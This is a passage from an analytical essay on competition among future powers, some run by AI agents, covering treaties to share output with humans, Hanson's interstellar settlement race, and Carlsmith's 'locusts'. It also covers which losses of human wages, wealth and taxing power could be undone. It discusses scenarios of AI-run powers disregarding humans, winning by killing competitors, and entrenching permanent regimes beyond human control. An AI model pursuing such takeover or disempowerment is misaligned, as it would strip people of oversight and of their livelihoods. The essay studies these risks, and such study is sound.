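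A power's spending on its people is harder to observe than a boat in the wrong place, but cheating would take time to produce a large advantage. In the illustration, a power that secretly gave one percentage point less than it had promised would gain a 7 percent advantage over ten doublings and a 36 percent advantage over 44. Inspectors would have many years to catch the cheating if the economy doubled every five years, but if it doubled every month, ten doublings would take only ten months.

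Assadi gives two reasons why even rational states fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all. They often can't reveal how strong they are without becoming weaker, and they can't bind themselves to keep a promise. New technology might help with both. Cryptographic methods can already prove some facts without revealing anything else, so a state might one day prove that it had paid its people without opening its weapons programme to inspectors.

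A power with no humans to support would have little reason to sign an agreement to share with people. All countries need the ozone layer, so they all gain from a treaty that protects it, but a state run by and for AI agents gains nothing directly from a transfer to people. To get it to sign, the other powers would have to offer it something, threaten it or refuse to trade with it.

A successful treaty would not necessarily refute Bostrom, because he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a possible singleton, and even a moral code widespread enough to enforce itself. His conclusion that only a singleton can reliably stop powers from competing is therefore less drastic than a call for a world state. But much of it follows from the definition, since any arrangement that reliably stopped them would count as a singleton.

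### Settling claims before the race

Growth could continue beyond the solar system, where the race might be much harsher. Hanson (1998) models this race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, with settlers who send small seed craft from one star to the next. He assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so it belongs to whoever arrives first. He also assumes that settlers' values vary and that the race lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

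The settlers at the front advance at the highest average speed they can sustain. They choose how far to travel, how long to grow at each stop, and how fast and tough to make their seeds. Their only limit is that each settlement must, on average, produce at least one successful successor. Most of the seeds die on the way. Settlers who use resources for anything except the next launch fall behind, so a frontier settlement that kept 1 percent for its humans would soon lose its place at the front. Hanson compares the resulting expansion to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

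Hanson deliberately leaves enforceable claims out of the model and lists property rights and coordination between colonies among the things that still need study. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he says that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

Agreed borders would make a large difference. If two powers each receive half the sky before anyone leaves, and one advances 1 percent more slowly because it shares, then at any later time it will have reached 0.97 times as much volume as its rival. If it advances 20 percent more slowly, it will have reached 0.51 times as much, far better than the 0.002 it could expect from 44 doublings. Without borders, the faster settlers could go around the slower ones and take the stars ahead of them.

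The penalty is smaller because space settlement can't keep growing exponentially. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) gives the reason, which is that every new entity takes up space. The volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, so a frontier that has been expanding for 1,000 years needs another 260 years to double the volume behind it, and each later doubling takes longer. A small disadvantage in speed therefore doesn't compound the way a disadvantage in exponential growth does.

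Copies could still multiply exponentially, so any power that didn't limit copying would return to a Malthusian condition, with or without borders.

Selection might also act over fewer generations than Hanson assumes. *Space races* replies that his settlers make short hops and so go through many generations. If seeds can travel very long distances, the race lasts only a few generations. It adds that competition within a civilization could still change its strategy.

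Rival powers might have time to agree on how to divide other star systems, because Hanson finds that settlers who want to stay at the front of the expansion shouldn't leave home until local growth has slowed. Claims within the solar system are more urgent. Forethought asks whether a country with 60 percent of world output could seize more than 90 percent of the resources around the Sun. A country that did so might have little reason to respect anyone else's claim to half of the other star systems.

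### Copying a rival's strategy

A power that cares about people could also compete as hard as its rival and share later. Christiano (2013) argues in *Why might the future be good* that selection favours patience rather than selfishness. Anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whether they eventually want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves.

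In the illustration, a power that made the fixed transfer throughout would end the race at 94 percent of its rival's size. If it then began to give its people 20 percent, they would receive almost 10 percent of the Sun's output. That is over 200 times what they would receive if it had given 20 percent all along.

Christiano explains why such patience hasn't already won. Animals pursue short-term goals, and children inherit only some of their parents' values. A foundation has a similar problem because it must hire from the general population and gradually takes on its staff's values. Machines that planned far ahead and passed on their goals exactly would have neither problem.

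A commenter asks why we should expect such machines to survive against cruder competitors. Christiano replies that a competitor that can't reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it first wins an irreversible victory, for example by killing everyone else. The commenter answers that the first systems with stable goals might be too inefficient to survive the competition. Christiano puts the chance that we will pass on our values at between 50 and 90 percent.

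Postponing also creates a political problem. A government that promises to share once the race is over can always point to a remaining rival as a reason to delay, and the people waiting may by then have no way to hold it to its promise.

In *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the assumption that holders of good values can always copy their competitors. He separates two problems that people often confuse. In an arms race, both sides waste resources and would prefer to stop, so an agreement can help them. The second problem is competition with what he calls locusts, agents that want to grow and consume as fast as possible for its own sake. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. A power that wanted to use the galaxy couldn't copy this without destroying what it was competing for, and it couldn't reach an agreement with the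 locusts, because they don't regard the burning as waste.

Carlsmith lists other strategies that a good power might be unable or unwilling to copy, such as lying or causing a great deal of suffering. Such a power may also have to protect fragile biological humans. A rival with no people of its own could threaten to release a plague, and the sharing power could not make an equal threat in return.

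How much this matters depends partly on whether defence would have the advantage in a space war. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that it would, but he doesn't share their confidence. A commenter on his talk puts the chance at about 80 percent, a personal judgement about technology that nobody has built, and concludes that leaving locusts alone would lose about a fifth of the future's value in expectation.

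Carlsmith's remedy is to stop anyone from creating locusts, or at least to keep them from growing powerful. This frightens him, because an authority able to enforce it everywhere could also become tyrannical or prevent all further change. Still, he thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of such control.

### What people could still undo

Low wages, a low human share and the loss of the power to tax could all seem permanent to those who live with them, but different people could reverse each of them.

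Low wages are the easiest to undo. A government can raise them within its borders by limiting the number of AI copies, reserving some jobs for people or subsidizing pay. If it acts alone, it may lose some growth, and employers may move work abroad. It can also leave wages low and support people in other ways, so wages could stay near zero for centuries without anyone being poor.

A low human share is harder to reverse. If people owned 0.1 percent of all wealth and spent almost nothing, while other owners earned the same return and spent 2 percent of their wealth each year, people would need about 350 years to own half. If the other owners spent equally little, people could never close the gap by saving. A government could close it much faster by transferring shares to people, but only if it could enforce the transfer on the owners. If most wealth belonged to agents in a rival country, the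 government would need that country's agreement, or a singleton would have to make the transfer.

Losing the power to tax is the most serious loss, because taxation is the main way to reverse the other two. If owners have only moved their capital abroad, governments can recover the power by acting together. If a rival has conquered the country, or officials with automated police no longer answer to voters, people depend on whoever controls the use of force, or on outside help. Either could happen while people were still rich and held a large share, and they would then keep their property only as long as the new rulers allowed it.

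In the past, even the most secure rulers died, and their successors often wanted something else. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age, could preserve their goals exactly, and could return to an earlier state if those goals drifted. A regime that relied on them might therefore last far longer than any human dynasty.

A singleton could raise wages and restore the human share without fear of competitors. Bostrom accepts that it might also increase the risk of a permanent, oppressive global regime. If a singleton took away people's power to tax, no other country could help them get it back.
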